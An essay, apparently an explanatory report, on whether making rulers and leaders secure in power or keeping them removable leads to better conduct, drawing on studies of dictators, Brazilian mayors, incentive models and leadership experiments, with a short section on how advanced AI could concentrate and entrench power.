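# The conflict between securing power and keeping it accountable

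## What does it mean for power to be secure, and for it to be accountable?

Every institution that gives people power also determines, deliberately or not, how easily they can lose it. Constitutions do this through elections and fixed terms, companies through boards that can dismiss a chief executive, and dictatorships mostly through the army. Research in political economy and social psychology offers reasons to make removal harder, because people who fear losing power often use it badly, but also reasons to make it easier, because people who cannot lose power have little reason to use it well.

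Suppose a ruler fears a coup. The generals and ministers who run his country are also the people best placed to overthrow him, so he gets rid of the able ones and keeps the harmless ones. Now suppose he fears an election instead. Voters will learn something of what he did with their taxes, so he steals less than he would like.

*Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) recounts how Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, began to purge his inner circle in 1978, when the economy was collapsing and the army was restless. His vice-president and army commander, General Adrisi, had a highly suspicious car accident. Regiments loyal to Adrisi revolted, Amin's troops chased the survivors into Tanzania, and a war followed. Other dictators purge too. *The Morning After* (Bokobza et al., The Journal of Politics) tracked over 23,000 cabinet members in the world's dictatorships from 1966 to 2016. In the year after a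 failed coup, rulers replaced an extra 8 to 11 percent of the cabinet. Ministers of defence and foreign affairs and holders of the highest posts were most at risk, especially if they were new or came from outside the ruler's party, while loyal veterans with minor portfolios were as safe as before. Fear can't be the whole explanation, because a failed coup gives the ruler more reason to purge and also leaves him stronger for a while, so he has more freedom to do it.

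Some evidence on elections as a check on power comes from Brazil, where mayors may serve at most two terms in a row, so only first-term mayors have to think about the next vote. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used government audits to estimate that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 percent fewer resources than those who could not. Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, weakened that finding with more data. They used a language model to code 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015 and found a smaller effect, statistically significant on only one of three measures of corruption. The effect was close to zero from 2005 to 2012 and large again from 2013 to 2015.

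One claim is that security improves a ruler's conduct. A ruler who expects to stay in power has no need to strike first and, as Olson (1993) argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, has a stake in the prosperity of the people he taxes. The other claim is that insecurity improves conduct, because a ruler whom others can remove for misconduct has a reason to avoid it. Stated this baldly, the claims cannot both be right, but they leave out what the ruler is secure from. Amin feared his own officers and the mayors feared their voters, and it is far from obvious that relieving one fear would have the same effect as relieving the other.

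### Power, security and accountability

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They adapt this from the sociologist Max Weber, who wrote of the *probability* that someone will carry out his own will despite resistance. Weber's wording is useful because it treats power as a matter of degree and applies to chief executives and police chiefs as well as kings.

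Power is secure when its holder expects to keep it, and contestable when others have a real chance of taking it away, lawfully or unlawfully. The two are nearly opposites, but security in this sense depends on what the holder believes, while contestability depends on the actual situation. A king can expect to keep his throne on the night before a mutiny, and a tyrant can fear losing power and purge officers who never thought of rebelling.

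A ruler's fear of a coup can differ from the actual risk, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, re-ran the study of cabinet purges and confirmed its main results. They then replaced actual coup attempts with an estimate of each country's yearly coup risk, based on factors such as the time since the last attempt and the number of coups in the previous five years. The effect held when they compared each country with itself over time, but it was no longer significant when they compared each leader only with himself in other years. Perhaps rulers do not react to coup risk until someone tries to overthrow them. Or perhaps a risk score built largely on a country's past changes too little during one ruler's time in office to show an effect. Either way, it would be unwise to use calculated risk as a measure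 of how much rulers fear a coup.

Power is accountable when its holder must answer for its use to someone who can find out what was done, judge it and impose sanctions. This definition follows Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the institutions of the European Union, which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can question him and pass judgement, and he may face consequences. On Bovens's account, an actor who cannot face consequences is only supplying information. Transparency is not enough for a similar reason, since a government can publish every document it has and still face no particular body with the standing to question it.

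Bovens treats a fairly broad range of things as consequences, including fines, a veto on the actor's decisions, and the ruin of a reputation, as with the former European commissioner Edith Cresson, whose public career collapsed amid publicity about alleged nepotism. Because dismissal is only one possible consequence, power can be secure and accountable at once, at least in principle.

A judge with life tenure is the standard example of power that is both secure and accountable. No minister or voter can dismiss her for a ruling they dislike. But the law binds her, she gives her reasons in public, and unless she sits on the highest court, other judges can examine those reasons and overturn her decision. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, add that a judge is not just an agent of those who appointed her. Part of her duty is to refuse them when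 their wishes would distort the law. Holding her to account means asking whether she did her job properly, not whether she pleased anyone.

A warlord's power can be insecure without being accountable. In 1920s China, leaders of armed bands conquered territory, appointed themselves its lords and taxed it heavily. Olson gives the example of Feng Yu-hsiang, whose army suppressed bandits and whose subjects mostly seem to have preferred him to the bandits. Anyone with a bigger army could take Feng's power, but nobody had a recognised right to ask him where the taxes went. People often describe the use of force as "holding someone accountable", but Grant and Keohane would not call the threat from rival armies accountability. In their sense, accountability requires standards that both sides recognise and a recognised authority to apply them. The threat does constrain a warlord, but it does little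 to punish cruelty, because rivals invade provinces that are rich or badly defended.

Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability from checks and balances. A presidential veto stops an act before it takes effect, whereas in an impeachment legislators judge conduct afterwards, although the prospect of judgement can deter misconduct beforehand. They show that accountability depends on who does the judging. World Bank officials consider themselves accountable because they answer to their superiors and ultimately to the member states. Campaigners call the bank unaccountable because it does not answer to the poor people its projects affect. Both descriptions are accurate because they refer to accountability to different groups.

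### Secure against what?

A power holder can be secure against at least four things: lawful removal, unlawful removal, loss of the means to rule, and punishment after leaving power.

Goemans codes a leader's removal as lawful when it follows the country's explicit rules or established conventions, as with an election defeat, a term limit or a voluntary retirement, and as unlawful when it breaks them, as with a coup, a revolt or an assassination. He also counts an impeachment as unlawful if the constitutional court later ruled against it. He applied this coding to 2,130 leaders in 164 countries between 1919 and 2003 and found that the risks of lawful and unlawful removal do not rise and fall together. Leaders who had held office before ran a lower risk of lawful removal and a higher risk of unlawful removal. Defeat in an international crisis raised only the risk of unlawful removal. An analysis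 that lumps all exits together gives a misleading average of such effects. A ruler can therefore reduce one risk while increasing the other. If he cancels elections, voters can no longer remove him, but rivals who want him gone have only unlawful ways to do it.

Losing the means to rule is less dramatic. The holder keeps the title, but the people who carry out his orders stop doing so. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always relied on military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, and heads of companies on boards and executives. Further down, both have needed workers or soldiers. A general who could lead a coup can instead keep his troops in barracks, which requires no plot and no successor in mind. Amin was still president when two of his regiments turned on him. This dependence limits power holders every day, even those who face no election or serious rival,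 because almost every order passes through somebody who might refuse it.

The last danger is punishment after leaving office, and the risk varies greatly with how a leader leaves. Goemans found that 8 percent of leaders who left lawfully suffered exile, prison or death within a year, compared with 80 percent of those whom others removed unlawfully. Of this second group, 41 percent went into exile, 22 percent to prison, and 18 percent were killed. This simple cross-tabulation doesn't prove that the manner of exit causes the punishment, since countries prone to coups may treat all their former leaders more harshly. But Goemans plausibly suggests that successful plotters need to stop the old ruler from coming back. He adds that a leader who already expects to lose everything has little more to lose from a reckless act, such as starting a war.

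One remedy is an exit guarantee, a promise that power holders who step down will keep their life, liberty or property. It makes them secure against punishment, though not in office. But fear of punishment can also restrain power holders, and a guarantee that removes the fear would remove that restraint. Dahis and colleagues found that prosecution was more likely for Brazilian mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 than for those elected in 2000, and they think this probably helps to explain why the prospect of re-election made so little difference in those years. Prosecutors can charge even a mayor who will not face another election.

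### Conditional and unconditional security

Whether security depends on the holder's conduct also matters. It is unconditional if the holder is equally likely to keep power however they behave, and conditional if they are likely to keep power when they behave well and unlikely to when they behave badly.

Two provincial governors might each seem, to an outsider, to have a 90% chance of still being in office next year. The first inherited his province and would lose it only if a neighbour invaded, which is equally likely whether or not he is honest. The second serves under an inspector who dismisses thieves and keeps everyone else, and the outsider's estimate of 90% rests only on a guess that one governor in ten steals. Wanting to stay in office gives the first governor no reason to be honest, but it gives the second a strong reason, and if he is honest he has almost nothing to fear.

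A second-term mayor in Brazil is certain to leave office whatever he does, so he is not secure. Ferraz and Finan therefore did not find that secure mayors stole more. If anything, the mayors who stole more were those with no prospect of staying, while first-term mayors had a chance of staying that depended on how voters judged them. Amin's position looks more like that of the second-term mayor, except that he could fight back. If he believed that his officers would move against him whatever he did, restraint would not have made him safer. It's possible, then, that fear does harm when good conduct can't relieve it and good when it can, in which case the two claims are compatible.

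Security that lasts only while the holder behaves does not always protect the public. A dictator whose generals will support him for as long as he pays them has conditional security, but it depends only on how he treats the generals. Conditional security protects the public only if the holder is accountable, which means that somebody finds out what he did, judges it by a standard the public would accept, and can act on the verdict. The forum that judges him must also be mostly right. If the inspector often dismisses honest governors by mistake, honesty protects them less, and their position becomes more like that of the man waiting for an invasion.

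### Why advanced AI raises the question

Advanced AI could give unusual power to a person, company or state that controls it, making that holder an AI-empowered actor. A few companies already control some of the necessary inputs. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Owning computers does not by itself let a firm get its way against resistance, and these firms have competitors, regulators and shareholders. But if an actor does gain this kind of power, everyone else will have to decide whether to reassure it, as the argument from Amin's purges suggests, or keep threatening to remove it, as the argument from the mayors suggests.

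AI could also change what it takes to be secure. If machines can do the work of officials, soldiers and employees, a ruler or a company head need not worry that those people will refuse orders. That would weaken a safeguard that has operated under almost every regime in history, even if no one used AI in a coup. This matters for entrenchment, in which power holders use their position to make themselves harder to remove, and for lock-in, in which a state of affairs becomes very hard to reverse. Stead and Hobbs note that leadership has often changed simply because a leader died, and that values built into AI systems might persist without any such interruption. When making an ordinary ruler secure turned out to be a mistake, the ruler's death at least limited how long it lasted.

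## Why might a secure ruler do less harm?

Most arguments for making rulers secure apply even to rulers who are greedy or frightened. A greedy ruler may take better care of a source of income if he expects to keep receiving it, and a frightened one may stop hurting people once he no longer has to do so to survive.

### Greed with a long time horizon

In *Federalist No. 72*, published in 1788 while Americans were deciding whether to ratify their new constitution, Alexander Hamilton argued that a greedy president might do less harm if he could hope to stay in office. He was opposing proposals to bar a president from serving again after his term, either for a while or for good. A greedy man who knew he must give up the office's income on a certain date would make the most of the opportunity while it lasted, by corrupt means if necessary. With some prospect of staying, the same man might content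 himself with the normal rewards of the job and be unwilling to risk them.

Hamilton made similar points about better and worse motives. A president who loves fame, he argued, will start a large public project if he expects to finish it, but may not bother if he must leave it, and his reputation, to an incompetent or hostile successor. An ambitious president who is sure to lose his place however well he behaves is much more tempted to keep it illegally than one who might keep it by doing his duty. In *Federalist No. 71*, one essay earlier, Hamilton had given the general principle behind these points, that people care about what they have in proportion to how firmly they hold it.

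Hamilton was defending security that depends on good conduct. His avaricious man behaves well because doing so might prolong his time in office, and the people can still turn him out, much like a first-term mayor in Brazil. Nothing in the essay supports a presidency for life. But part of the reasoning applies even to a ruler who never faces a vote, because anyone who expects to keep collecting an income has something to lose by destroying its source.

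Suppose a ruler can either seize everything his subjects own, which gives him an amount C once and leaves nothing to collect afterwards, or tax them and collect T every year he stays in power. Let p be the chance that he survives in power from one year to the next, and let δ be his discount factor, the value to him today of one coin received in a year. Today, the taxes are worth T for this year, δpT for next year, (δp)²T for the year after, and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δp). He does better by taxing whenever this total is more than C.

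Let C be 100, T be 30 and δ be 0.95. If the ruler has a 90 percent chance of surviving each year, taxing is worth 30/0.145, or about 207, so he leaves his subjects their property. If his chance is 50 percent, taxing is worth 30/0.525, or about 57, so he takes everything, though he is no greedier than before. Taxing and taking everything are worth the same to him when his chance of survival is about 74 percent.

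This argument assumes that plunder destroys the ruler's own future income. Suppose instead that he can seize the 100 and still collect 20 a year afterwards, perhaps because he robbed the merchants and left the farmers alone. Seizing is then worth 100 + 20δp/(1 − δp), which is more than he would get by only collecting the 20 a year, however secure he is.

| Yearly chance of survival | Average years in power | Value of taxing | Value of seizing, no income afterwards | Value of seizing, 20 a year afterwards |
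|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 57 | 100 | 118 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 90 | 100 | 140 |
| 90% | 10 | 207 | 100 | 218 |
| 99% | 100 | 504 | 100 | 416 |

The ruler with a 90 percent chance of survival now robs the merchants. He would profit more from leaving them alone only if his chance were above about 92 percent. If robbing them did not reduce his later income, he would do it however secure he was.

A fixed departure date seems to be worse than an uncertain one, even if the ruler stays equally long on average. A ruler with a 90 percent chance of surviving each year stays for ten years on average, but his incentives are the same every year, so he never has a reason to switch from taxing to seizing. A ruler with a fixed term of ten years taxes for nine and seizes everything in the tenth. A longer term only delays the seizure. Hamilton's avaricious man has the same incentive to plunder before he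 has to leave.

Patience matters as much as survival. If δ is 0.7, even a ruler who is certain to stay forever values taxing at exactly 100, so making him safer can at best leave him indifferent between the two options. The p in the sum is the ruler's own estimate, so protecting him lengthens his time horizon only if he believes he is protected.

### The stationary bandit

Olson explained the same logic with a story about bandits. Roving bandits rob a village and move on. They gain nothing by leaving anything behind, since the next gang would take it, and villagers who expect to lose everything produce little. A bandit leader strong enough to hold a territory does better to drive out the other gangs and take a regular share of what people produce, so that they have a reason to keep producing. Olson called him a stationary bandit and gave the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang as an example.

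A secure ruler has an encompassing interest, a stake of his own in the prosperity of the people he rules. If he takes half of everyone's income, he bears half of every loss he causes, while a pickpocket in a large city makes the city poorer but bears almost none of the loss.

Martin McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, put this into equations. Their autocrat chooses a tax rate and an amount to spend on public goods, such as order and roads, so as to keep as much as possible for himself. Take an invented case in which national income is 100(1 − t) when the tax rate is t, because people work less as the rate rises. His revenue is then 100t(1 − t), which is highest at a rate of 50 percent, where national income is 50 and he collects 25. At 60 percent, income would fall to 40 and he would collect only 24. So he stops at 50 percent out of self-interest alone,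 although that is still a very heavy tax.

His interest in roads is similar. At a tax rate of one half, he receives half of whatever a road adds to national income, so he builds it only if it adds at least twice what it costs. He won't build a road that costs 10 and adds 15, even though it would make the country richer.

Roads also pay back slowly, so the ruler's time horizon matters here. Suppose a road costs 10 and adds 4 a year to national income starting next year, of which the ruler takes 2. If he has a 90 percent chance of surviving each year, those future taxes are worth about 12 to him, so he builds the road. At 50 percent they are worth about 2, so he does not.

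Olson argued that as an autocrat's time horizon shrinks, he gains by confiscating any asset worth more today than the tax it would yield during his remaining time. He also stops caring whether courts enforce long-term contracts, refuses to pay his debts, and prints money to spend now, though this causes inflation later. An autocrat with no interest in the future has the same incentives as a roving bandit. Olson concluded that subjects have good reason to wish their king a long life, and that they may gain from a dynasty, because a king who cares about his heirs' revenue looks further ahead.

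Olson thought that property was safest in lasting democracies, where the courts and laws that protect defeated candidates also protect merchants. Nobody can force an autocrat to keep a promise, so his subjects can never be sure that he won't confiscate what they own when he falls ill or a rival appears.

The stationary bandit has a reason to restrain himself only if his money comes from what his subjects produce. If it comes from an oil well, he can ruin everyone who doesn't work there and lose little revenue. Even a ruler who lives on taxes has a reason to protect people only to the extent that they pay him. He gains no revenue by sparing a minority too poor to tax, or a dissident whose death wouldn't reduce tax receipts. The argument also ignores how his treatment of his subjects affects his chance of staying in power. A ruler who suspects that richer subjects would be harder to control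 may prefer to keep them poor, and in some later formal models a more secure ruler takes more from his subjects.

### Fear of what follows office

Hamilton noticed another way an approaching exit might affect a president. Firm decisions make enemies, and a president who must soon leave office knows he will face their resentment as an equal, or perhaps as an inferior. Judging by Goemans's figures on exile, prison and death, the consequences can be much worse for a dictator.

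*Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line* (Larcom, Sarr and Willems, 2016) models a dictator whose past crimes make losing power dangerous. In each period he has a fixed fund z, from a source such as mines or foreign aid, and divides it between repression r and his own consumption c, which counts as theft. Both add to his stock of wrongdoings, S, which becomes mS + r + χc in the next period. The share of past wrongs that people have neither forgiven nor forgotten is m, and χ is the weight of a unit of theft relative to a unit of repression.

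Once an opposition has organised, it ousts the ruler with probability h(r), which falls as he increases repression, r. If ousted, he suffers a punishment Ψ(S) that grows with S, his stock of wrongdoings, so his expected punishment is h(r)Ψ(S). The more wrong he has done, the more an extra unit of repression is worth to him. This value rises with S at the rate −h′(r)Ψ′(S), which is positive because h falls with r and Ψ rises with S.

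The effect is large in their numerical example, where z is 50, the punishment is equal to S and h(r) is 1/(1 + e^(0.073r)). A dictator who does not repress has an even chance of losing power in each period. If he spends 20 on repression, the risk falls to about 19 percent. This lowers the expected punishment from 10 to about 4 for a dictator with a stock of 20, and from 50 to about 19 for one with a stock of 100. Both give up the same amount of luxury, but the second reduces his expected punishment five times as much. He therefore represses more, which further increases the punishment he would face if he lost power.

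As a result, a dictator who faces an organised opposition ends up in one of two self-sustaining steady states. In one, he has done little wrong and has little to fear, so he represses lightly, and people forget old wrongs about as fast as he commits new ones. In the other, he has done so much wrong that he dare not lose power, and the repression that keeps him in power also keeps his stock of wrongdoings, S, high. He drifts towards moderation if S is below a critical level and towards tyranny if it is above.

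If he can foresee all this, it is puzzling that he would ever start. Larcom and colleagues answer that he doesn't know how much he can get away with. Organising an opposition burdens its members, so they tolerate some wrongdoing first. The point at which they stop tolerating it is the Mogadishu line of the title, a phrase borrowed from peacekeeping, where it means the point at which foreign troops stop keeping the peace and start to fight. The dictator steals a little, and when nothing happens, he raises his estimate of the limit and steals a little more. If he had known where the line was, he would have stopped short of it.

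A dictator's response to opposition depends on how much wrongdoing he has already committed. If the opposition organises early, while his wrongdoing is still below a critical level, he is better off reforming than fighting. If it organises after he has passed that level, he fights. Protest can therefore make a dictator better or worse, depending on how much he already has to fear.

#### Mugabe and Rawlings

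Robert Mugabe has been cited as an example of a dictator who faced strong opposition too late. He came to power in Zimbabwe in 1980 preaching reconciliation, and literacy rose from 45 to 80 percent over the decade. But the state also killed supporters of his rival Joshua Nkomo during those years, in a campaign known as Gukurahundi. Nobody punished Mugabe for it, and one biographer thought he then began to believe he could get away with anything. His rule became much more repressive after a strong opposition party, the Movement for Democratic Change, appeared. His former spokesman Jonathan Moyo said that Gukurahundi was hanging over his head and partly explained his need to stay in office until he died.

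Jerry Rawlings seized power in Ghana in December 1981, and killings, arrests and torture followed. He soon faced unrest at home and pressure from abroad. In the 1990s he allowed elections and a liberal constitution, and when his two terms ended he handed power to a rival he had beaten in the 1996 election. This was Ghana's first peaceful transfer of power since independence in 1957. In Larcom and colleagues' interpretation, Rawlings met opposition before he had done enough harm to make moderation dangerous for him.

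Both stories fit, but nobody can observe the critical level, so we can only tell which side of it a dictator was on from how he turned out. Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea is on their list of dictators who improved. His troops killed several hundred protesters in Gwangju in 1980, but he relaxed his rule and stepped down in 1988. If he had stayed in power, the same massacre could easily have been used to explain why.

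How long people remember also matters. In the numerical example, they forget 40 percent of past wrongs each period. If a period is a year, people hold less than 1 percent of a massacre against the dictator ten years later, whereas Gukurahundi supposedly drove Mugabe's behavior for decades. Explaining his case would require much longer memories or a steady series of newer crimes.

Larcom and colleagues also simulate a cruel dictator who ends up gentler than a kinder one, which they take to suggest that circumstances may matter more than character. But they gave the cruel dictator a smaller fund (40 instead of 50), a more forgetful public and more patience, so early opposition is not the only thing that helped him. Their proof of how the stock of wrongdoings settles covers only a special case, in which the dictator enjoys repression and the public does not hold his thefts against him. For the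 ordinary thief, their main case, they rely on numerical runs. These are reasons to treat the model as an account of how fear could produce tyranny, not as evidence of how often it does.

#### What would help such a dictator?

Larcom and colleagues first recommend more accountability. If citizens can learn what a ruler does and object early, he meets resistance while he can still safely stop. They argue that this also serves the dictator, because he comes to regret entering the repressive steady state. Their evidence for regret is thin. In 2003 a former minister asked Mugabe where it had all gone wrong, and Mugabe recalled how much he had enjoyed their trips around the country in the old days, which might express remorse or only nostalgia.

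Larcom and colleagues' second recommendation is to limit the money that an unaccountable ruler can divert. With a smaller fund he cannot pay for the heavy repression that sustains the bad steady state, and if the fund is small enough, that steady state disappears. Foreign aid to Zimbabwe rose from 26 million dollars in 1979 to 849 million in 1984, partly as a reward for Mugabe's good behaviour, and they suspect that it contributed to his later misrule. They also cite Joseph Wright's 2008 finding that dictators with short time horizons were more likely to misuse aid to stay in power. They admit that researchers disagree about whether windfalls such as oil cause violence.

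A third possibility is an exit guarantee. Mugabe was reportedly ready to step down after losing an election in 2008, but his generals, who feared prosecution at the International Criminal Court, talked him out of it. A guarantee made only to the ruler may therefore fail, because the people around him may still fear prosecution. Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2013), in *What shall we do with the bad dictator?*, found that a firm commitment to prosecute can deter atrocities but can also tempt some dictators to behave worse to obtain an amnesty.

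An exit guarantee would give the dictator in the model less reason to repress his opponents, though also less reason to be careful before they organised. Safety in office would work differently. If he were certain that no opposition would ever form, he would repress nobody, because repression would gain him nothing, and he would spend the entire fund on himself in every period. (This assumes that he takes no pleasure in cruelty.)

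Olson's secure ruler restrains his greed, but this dictator does not, because the fund z is the same next year however much he takes this year. In this model, mines and foreign aid are income that plunder cannot destroy, so a ruler who lives on them has no reason to look after anything. Security may therefore stop a ruler from killing people without reducing how much he steals from them.

### A mind freed from self-defence

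A much older argument is that fear distorts a ruler's judgement. In Xenophon's dialogue *Hiero*, from the fourth century BC, the tyrant of Syracuse complains that he recognises brave, wise and just men as well as anyone does, but fears them. The brave might fight for freedom, the wise might plot, and the people might want the just to rule them. Once he has got rid of these men, he has only bad or servile ones left to employ. Machiavelli, in *The Prince*, thought that a hereditary ruler has less reason to offend his subjects than a new one, and that they love him more for it.

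The claim is that a ruler who no longer has to defend himself can appoint able people, listen to bad news and think about the country. Unlike Olson's argument, it doesn't assume that he profits from his subjects' prosperity. Social psychologists have tested a similar claim in experiments on people whose power is unstable.

Security makes a ruler less harmful only if he was harming people to protect himself and now feels safe. A ruler who persecutes a minority because he hates it will not stop when his rivals are gone, and may have more time to do it.

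The effect of security also depends on what the ruler paid attention to when he was afraid. A frightened ruler spends some of his attention on his generals, and the country would be better off if he didn't. But he may also watch the price of bread, because he knows that hungry people riot. If he feels safe from the crowd as well as the generals, he can stop paying attention to that price.

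## Do people with shaky power behave worse?

Hiero's complaint is hard to check on a real tyrant, because nobody can watch the same man rule both with and without the fear of losing power. Psychologists have instead run small experiments in which they put volunteers in charge of a group, tell some that they may lose the position and others that they can't, and record how they use their authority. Other researchers have asked managers how much they worry about losing power and their staff how the managers behave. Evidence about rulers is scarcer and harder to interpret.

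### Keeping able people down

*The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reported five experiments of this kind, and *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) reviewed them along with several follow-ups. The leaders could direct the group's work, evaluate its members and decide each member's reward. Some leaders learned that their role was fixed, while others learned that the experimenters might reassign roles during the session, depending on how everyone performed. A third set of volunteers worked in groups of equals.

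The volunteers also answered questions about why they might want high rank. Those who liked to give orders and have authority over people scored high on dominance motivation, while those who wanted people to admire them and ask their advice scored high on prestige motivation. People who score high on one tend to score high on the other (correlations of about 0.30 to 0.65), so the analysis estimated the effect of each motive while holding the other constant.

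In one experiment, a group had to build a puzzle, and the experimenter casually mentioned that one member was especially good at the task. The leader could make that person the director, who gave instructions, the builder, or the timer, who only held a stopwatch. Leaders high in dominance motivation tended to make the expert the timer when their own position as leader was unstable. In another experiment, more people had turned up than the task needed, and the leader had a say in whom to send away. The same kind of leader tended to send away the expert and keep a member the experimenter had described as inept. In a third, the leader had clues that would help everyone and chose how many to share. Leaders high in dominance motivation whose positions were unstable kept most of the best clues to themselves.

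Most leaders behaved well. Those low in dominance motivation worked for the group even when they might lose their position, and so did domineering leaders whose position was safe. Power alone did not make leaders behave badly, which fits the finding in *When those who know do share* that social power did not undermine information sharing.

The follow-ups show the same pattern with other tasks. Mead and Maner (2012), in *On keeping your enemies close*, told leaders that the group would do best if they and the expert worked in separate rooms. Domineering leaders in unstable positions chose to share a room anyway. When such leaders arranged the seating, they put their own chair about 5 inches from the expert's, compared with about 25 inches in a group of equals. In other experiments, such leaders restricted the messages the expert could exchange with colleagues, or put the expert in a room alone,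 although they knew the group would perform better face to face.

An effect that appears only in one kind of person under one condition is easy to find by chance, so it is reassuring that this one recurred with different tasks, although the follow-ups shared a laboratory and a basic set-up with the originals. The pattern also suggests that, if domineering people do most of the damage, an organisation could try to choose different leaders rather than make its leaders more secure. *Cheating at the Top* found that a person's dominance explains dishonesty more consistently than the power they hold. Making a dishonest person safe in office would not make them honest. Choosing people who want admiration may not solve the problem, though. Stone, in *Why Bad Bosses Sabotage Their Teams*, quotes Maner on preliminary evidence that such leaders will also undermine the group if that preserves their prestige.

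Competition with another group removed the effect in Maner and Mead's experiments. Perhaps a leader who might lose to outsiders needs the expert more than he fears him. This seems a poor reason for groups to look for enemies, because a leader who benefits from an outside threat has a reason to exaggerate it. People exaggerate threats in this way in a money game described below.

### Distrust

Leaders may sideline able people because insecurity makes them suspicious. In *Leader power, power stability, and interpersonal trust* (2019), Mooijman, van Dijk and colleagues found in three experiments and a field study that people with unstable power trusted others less because they worried about losing it. In one experiment, 206 online participants imagined being vice-president of sales at a medium-sized company, and some learned that the company would move them to another division as part of a productivity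 initiative (Rice Business, *When Power Feels Precarious, Trust Falls Apart*). Those who saw their position as unstable distrusted their colleagues more, whether or not the company had explained the move, even though nothing in the story suggested that the colleagues were responsible for it.

*On the determinants and consequences of punishment goals*, a doctoral thesis (Mooijman, 2016), describes a related experiment in enough detail to judge it. In a game, 62 Dutch students could reallocate the chips that other players took from a common pool. Half were told that their position might change at random during the game, and the rest that it could not. On a seven-point scale of distrust towards the players, students with unstable positions averaged 4.44 and the others 3.72. The gap is about half a standard deviation, so if the scores follow a bell curve, about 70 percent of the insecure students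 were more distrustful than the average secure one.

With only 62 people, that estimate is very rough, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about one standard deviation. The manipulation was also weak. Students who had learned that their position could not change still rated its instability at 5.16 out of 7, against 5.71 for those who might lose it. In effect, the experiment compared people who felt insecure with people who felt slightly more insecure, so a large effect on trust would be surprising.

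In another experiment in the thesis, students first said whether having power mattered to them. Only 45 of 147 said yes. Among those 45, receiving power raised distrust by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but it had practically no effect on the rest. As with Maner and Mead's leaders, power changed the people who already wanted it.

Feenstra, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Antecedents of leaders' power sharing*, found across five studies that leaders in unstable positions shared less of their power, and that distrust was one reason. Feenstra, Stoker and Walter (2022), in *Macht en leiderschap*, an overview of Feenstra's doctoral research, add that such leaders are under more stress and involve their employees less in important decisions. The effects are stronger in leaders who score high on social dominance orientation, a general preference for some groups ranking above others.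 According to the University of Groningen's *The fear of losing power deters leaders from delegating*, frightened leaders tend to leave out senior employees in particular, who are presumably both the most useful people to consult and the most likely to replace them.

The stress of holding insecure power can be measured in the body. *Unstable power threatens the powerful and challenges the powerless* reports heart and blood vessel measurements from people working on a task in pairs. When the power difference could change, the more powerful member showed signs of threat and the less powerful member showed signs of healthy engagement. When the difference was fixed, the less powerful member showed signs of having given up. A secure boss may therefore be calmer but have a less motivated subordinate, a drawback that experiments on leaders alone will miss.

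### Taking more while it lasts

A distrustful leader can still be honest. *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it* (Wisse, Rus and colleagues, 2019) reports two field studies and an experiment on self-serving behaviour, which is closer to abuse than distrust is. The behaviour measured included taking credit for a subordinate's work and shifting blame onto subordinates.

The field studies took place in Dutch workplaces. Supervisors reported how much they feared that subordinates would undermine them or wanted their job, and the subordinates reported how often the supervisor behaved selfishly. Because the two measures came from different people, a supervisor's general gloominess could not create a link by colouring both answers. The correlation between fear and selfish behaviour was 0.28 among 159 pairs of supervisors and employees. It was 0.41 among 56 teams, though with so few teams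 the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.16 and 0.61.

If we take these correlations at face value, the supervisor's fear accounts for roughly 8 percent of the variation in selfish behaviour in the first study and 17 percent in the second. The behaviour was also rare, with average ratings of 1.30 in the first study and 1.54 in the second on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often").

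The field studies cannot show what caused what, as Wisse and colleagues acknowledge. A boss who takes credit for other people's work gives them a reason to undermine him, so he may be right to fear it. To test for causation, they asked 387 American supervisors to imagine running a marketing team. Some read that their employees supported them and that they would probably keep their position. Others read that their employees were slacking and sabotaging them to get their job. The supervisors who imagined sabotage scored 2.75 on a measure of how selfishly they would behave, compared with 2.34 for the others, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation.

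But the threatened supervisors in the scenario had disloyal employees as well as more to fear. Somebody who takes credit from a saboteur may be retaliating, or may think the saboteur doesn't deserve it. A scenario in which supervisors with loyal employees were losing their jobs through a merger would have separated fear from resentment. The experiment also recorded what supervisors thought they would do, which may differ from what they would do with a real bonus at stake.

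In all three studies, the effect of fear depended on how competitive the workplace was. The experiment described two companies, one that promoted only its top achievers and one where most employees had a chance of reward. Fear raised the score from 2.28 to 2.88 in the competitive company. In the other, the score rose from 2.40 to 2.62, a difference that could be due to chance. Wisse and colleagues suggest two explanations but cannot distinguish between them with their data. Losing may be worse where losers end up with nothing, or competition may encourage people to repay hostility in kind. If the first explanation is right, an organisation could reduce the harm by making demotion less damaging, without making anybody harder to demote.

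### Insecure leaders who are fairer

Insecurity sometimes makes leaders behave better. *Procedural justice enactment as an instrument of position protection* (Zheng, Schuh and colleagues, 2020) reports a field study and a laboratory experiment on leaders in unstable positions, which RSM's *Justice enactment* explains are positions that a subordinate could take over. These leaders showed more procedural justice, which means reaching decisions by fair methods, such as applying rules consistently and listening to those affected. They did so especially with subordinates they saw as highly competent but not very warm.

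These subordinates resemble the experts whom Maner and Mead's leaders sent away. In both cases, insecure leaders paid special attention to people able enough to replace them, but Maner and Mead's leaders sabotaged these rivals, whereas the other leaders placated them. The difference may depend on whether the rival can tell that he is being mistreated. A subordinate given the stopwatch does not know that the leader passed him over on purpose, but an employee whose manager breaks the rules against him knows it and can complain. Neither team tested this explanation, and the leaders' personalities may matter as much.

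Even so, the findings of Zheng and colleagues are only partly reassuring. If the leaders were fair in order to protect themselves, they had most reason to be fair to people who could threaten them. A less able employee, or a friendly one who would never make trouble, posed no threat and seems to have gained less from the boss's insecurity.

### Does it matter why the position is at risk?

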